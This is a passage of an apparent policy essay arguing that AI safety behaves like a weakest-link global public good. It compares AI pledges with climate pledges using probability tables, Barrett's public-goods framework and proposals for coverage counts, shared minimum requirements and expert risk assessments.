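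Later inventories show whether an emissions forecast was too high, as they did for Türkiye's. A forecast of catastrophe is much harder to test. Suppose someone in 2026 gives equal credence to the 10% and 0.1% forecasts, and no catastrophe happens by 2035. That outcome had a 99.9% chance under the lower forecast and a 90% chance under the higher one. After nine years, the observer should therefore favour the lower forecast by only 53% to 47%, and both governments could claim success.

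Forecasters would also have to decide which precautions count as business as usual. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. A government that left these out of its forecast could take credit for what the companies were already doing, just as it could with an existing efficiency law in a climate pledge.

Baseline targets are therefore the form of climate pledge least suited to AI. Where something is measurable, a government can set a target relative to its present level instead of a forecast. The United Nations panel cites tests in which up to 84% of attempts to subvert widely used coding agents succeeded. A government could pledge to bring that figure below 20% for agents sold in its market. Evaluators would have to keep the attacks up to date, but nobody would need to predict the rate without the pledge.

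### Total effort and the weakest link

Adding up countries' efforts might be a mistake even if each effort is measured well. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett sorts global public goods, which benefit every country including those that don't contribute to them, by how countries' contributions combine. Emission cuts are a "summation" good, because a cut has the same effect wherever it happens and only the total matters. Eradicating a disease is a "weakest link" good, because the disease survives if a single country fails to eliminate it. Barrett (2007), in *Why cooperate?*, describes weakest links as goods that depend on the states that contribute the least.

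Three premises would make AI safety a weakest-link good:

- A failure in one country can harm all the others. Emissions also do harm abroad, but each tonne adds only slightly to it, while one AI failure might cause a catastrophe by itself.
- Extra care elsewhere cannot make up for the failure. If one country emits 20 Mt too much, others can cut 20 Mt more.
- Every country in the comparison has developers who could cause such a failure.

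Suppose three states fit this description. Over some period, the safeguards in two of them each have a 99% chance of holding, and those in the third have an 80% chance. If failures are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.80, or 78%.

| Change | First state | Second state | Third state | Chance that all hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 78% |
| A strong state improves | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 79% |
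| Both strong states become perfect | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 80% |
| The weakest state improves | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 97% |

In the second row, the strong state cuts its own chance of failure by nine-tenths, but the world is hardly any safer. A ranking by effort might still put that state first. A global total of money spent or tests run would also rise in the second and third rows, although the risk barely falls.

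Adding up the three chances of failure would still work quite well if anyone could measure them. But governments can measure only things like staff and tests, and the sum of those is little help in judging the weakest state.

Incentives also differ. When one country cuts emissions, others may cut less because each further tonne they cut benefits them less. With weakest-link goods, a country's own care can become more valuable when others are careful. With careful partners, the third state's improvement from 0.80 to 0.99 raises the chance that all three states' safeguards hold by about 19 percentage points. If the first two states' safeguards each had only a 50% chance of holding, the same improvement would raise it by about 5.

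The two strong states may also do best to spend money helping the third. In the campaign against smallpox, by Barrett's figures, about $100 million in outside help contributed to benefits of $1.35 billion a year. Rich countries gained about $350 million of that because they could stop vaccinating. Yet they gave little voluntarily and the campaign nearly failed, so a strong incentive to help the weakest country does not guarantee that anyone will.

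Barrett thinks a treaty can help with summation goods, where countries' contributions add up, but may be inappropriate for weakest-link goods, which need every country to take part. The Paris Agreement still reduces emissions if the United States stays out, but an AI agreement between only the two strong states would leave nearly all the risk in place.

### How well the premises hold

The premise that AI could cause harm across borders is easiest to accept for the worst outcomes. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) argues that countries have reason to work together because AI-related harms "cannot be contained within jurisdictional boundaries".

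Careful developers can sometimes repair what a careless one would expose, so the claim that others cannot compensate is too strong. In 2026 Anthropic and other companies gave defenders early use of models that find software flaws. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser that April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Attackers can no longer exploit those bugs with a badly guarded model from another developer. Safety research can have a similar effect. Barrett calls a vaccine a "best shot" good because one country's discovery can serve everyone. A reliable way to train honest models would also be a best shot good.

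The number of countries that could cause a catastrophe is also small at present. Organisations in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world, according to the United Nations panel. If the third state's models are so weak that only one failure in a hundred would cause a catastrophe, the priorities reverse and the leading developers matter most. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then 97.8%. Improving the third state's safeguards to 0.99 raises it to 98.0%, while improving one strong state's to 0.999 raises it to 98.7%.

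That may not last. As training methods improve, more developers can reach a given capability, and some publish their models' weights, the learned values that let anyone run a model. Developers can't recall published weights, and users can remove the safeguards. The main concern is therefore the least careful developer with a sufficiently capable model, and the number of developers with such models keeps growing.

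Failures in different countries are probably not independent, but that doesn't make totals valid. In the extreme case, the strong states' safeguards fail only when the weak state's also fail. The chance that all the safeguards hold is then exactly 80%, the same as for the weak state alone, and improving a strong state's safeguards doesn't raise it.

Some harms don't fit the weakest-link description. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) distinguishes destruction by weak actors, concentration of power among strong actors, and loss of control to rogue AI systems. The most successful developer could concentrate power however careful it was about accidents.

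Other harms may accumulate much as emissions do. One study found that after several months of using AI, clinicians were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. No single hospital's decision to use AI would do much damage, but a widespread loss of skill could leave fewer people able to notice when AI systems are wrong. A total would be the right way to measure this kind of harm, but there is no unit for it yet because researchers lack methods for detecting such effects across a whole society.

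### Substitutes for a total

States could count how much their pledges cover. Suppose three countries' companies release 10, 20 and 5 large models, and their institutes test 10, 19 and 2 of them. Together they have tested 31 of 35, or 89%. If safety depends most on the country that tests the smallest share, the third country's 40% matters more, so a global summary should give the lowest share beside the overall one.

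Coverage counts are easy to produce and check, but they don't distinguish a thorough test from a superficial one, and governments may come to treat full coverage as the goal. The United Nations panel found more than 40 types of AI governance instrument in use, few of which anyone had assessed for real-world effect. Some are measured only by inputs, such as money or training programmes. A count of laws and institutes would be another input measure.

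Shared minimum requirements address the weakest link more directly. Every state with a leading developer might require outside testing before release, protection against theft of model weights and prompt notice of serious incidents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that even competitors gain from cooperating on risk-management standards and evaluations, as Boeing and Airbus do on aviation safety. Companies' existing frameworks are a starting point, although they differ in which risks they cover, where they set thresholds and what they do when a model crosses one.

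A common minimum would take away some of the freedom that brought nearly every country into the Paris Agreement. Negotiators might also lower it until the least willing developer's government could accept it, and a state that met it would get no credit for doing more. Persuading reluctant states could require both money and penalties. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, paid developing countries the extra cost of complying and restricted trade with countries outside it. Barrett considers it a spectacular success, but warns that threats to punish are less credible when carrying them out would also hurt the countries making them. Cutting off a country with a leading AI developer would probably hurt everyone who uses that developer's products.

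Experts could judge how much risk would remain if every state kept its pledge, which is what a total is supposed to show. Two international groups already have some of the breadth this would require. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*, and the UN panel has 40 members, including scientists from the United States, China and Russia. The United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027. Neither group makes policy recommendations, but either could describe the dangers that a set of pledges leaves uncovered.

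The main drawback is that outsiders couldn't reproduce the verdict as they can a sum of tonnes. The verdict would depend heavily on who sat on the panel, and agreement between these two groups would be weaker confirmation than it seemed, because Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. Experts should also publish their separate estimates, because if half of them put the remaining risk at 0.1% and half at 10%, the average of about 5% would describe nobody's view. The UN resolution that created the UN panel limits it to non-military AI, so even a unanimous judgement from its members would leave out military systems, which governments are least willing to discuss.
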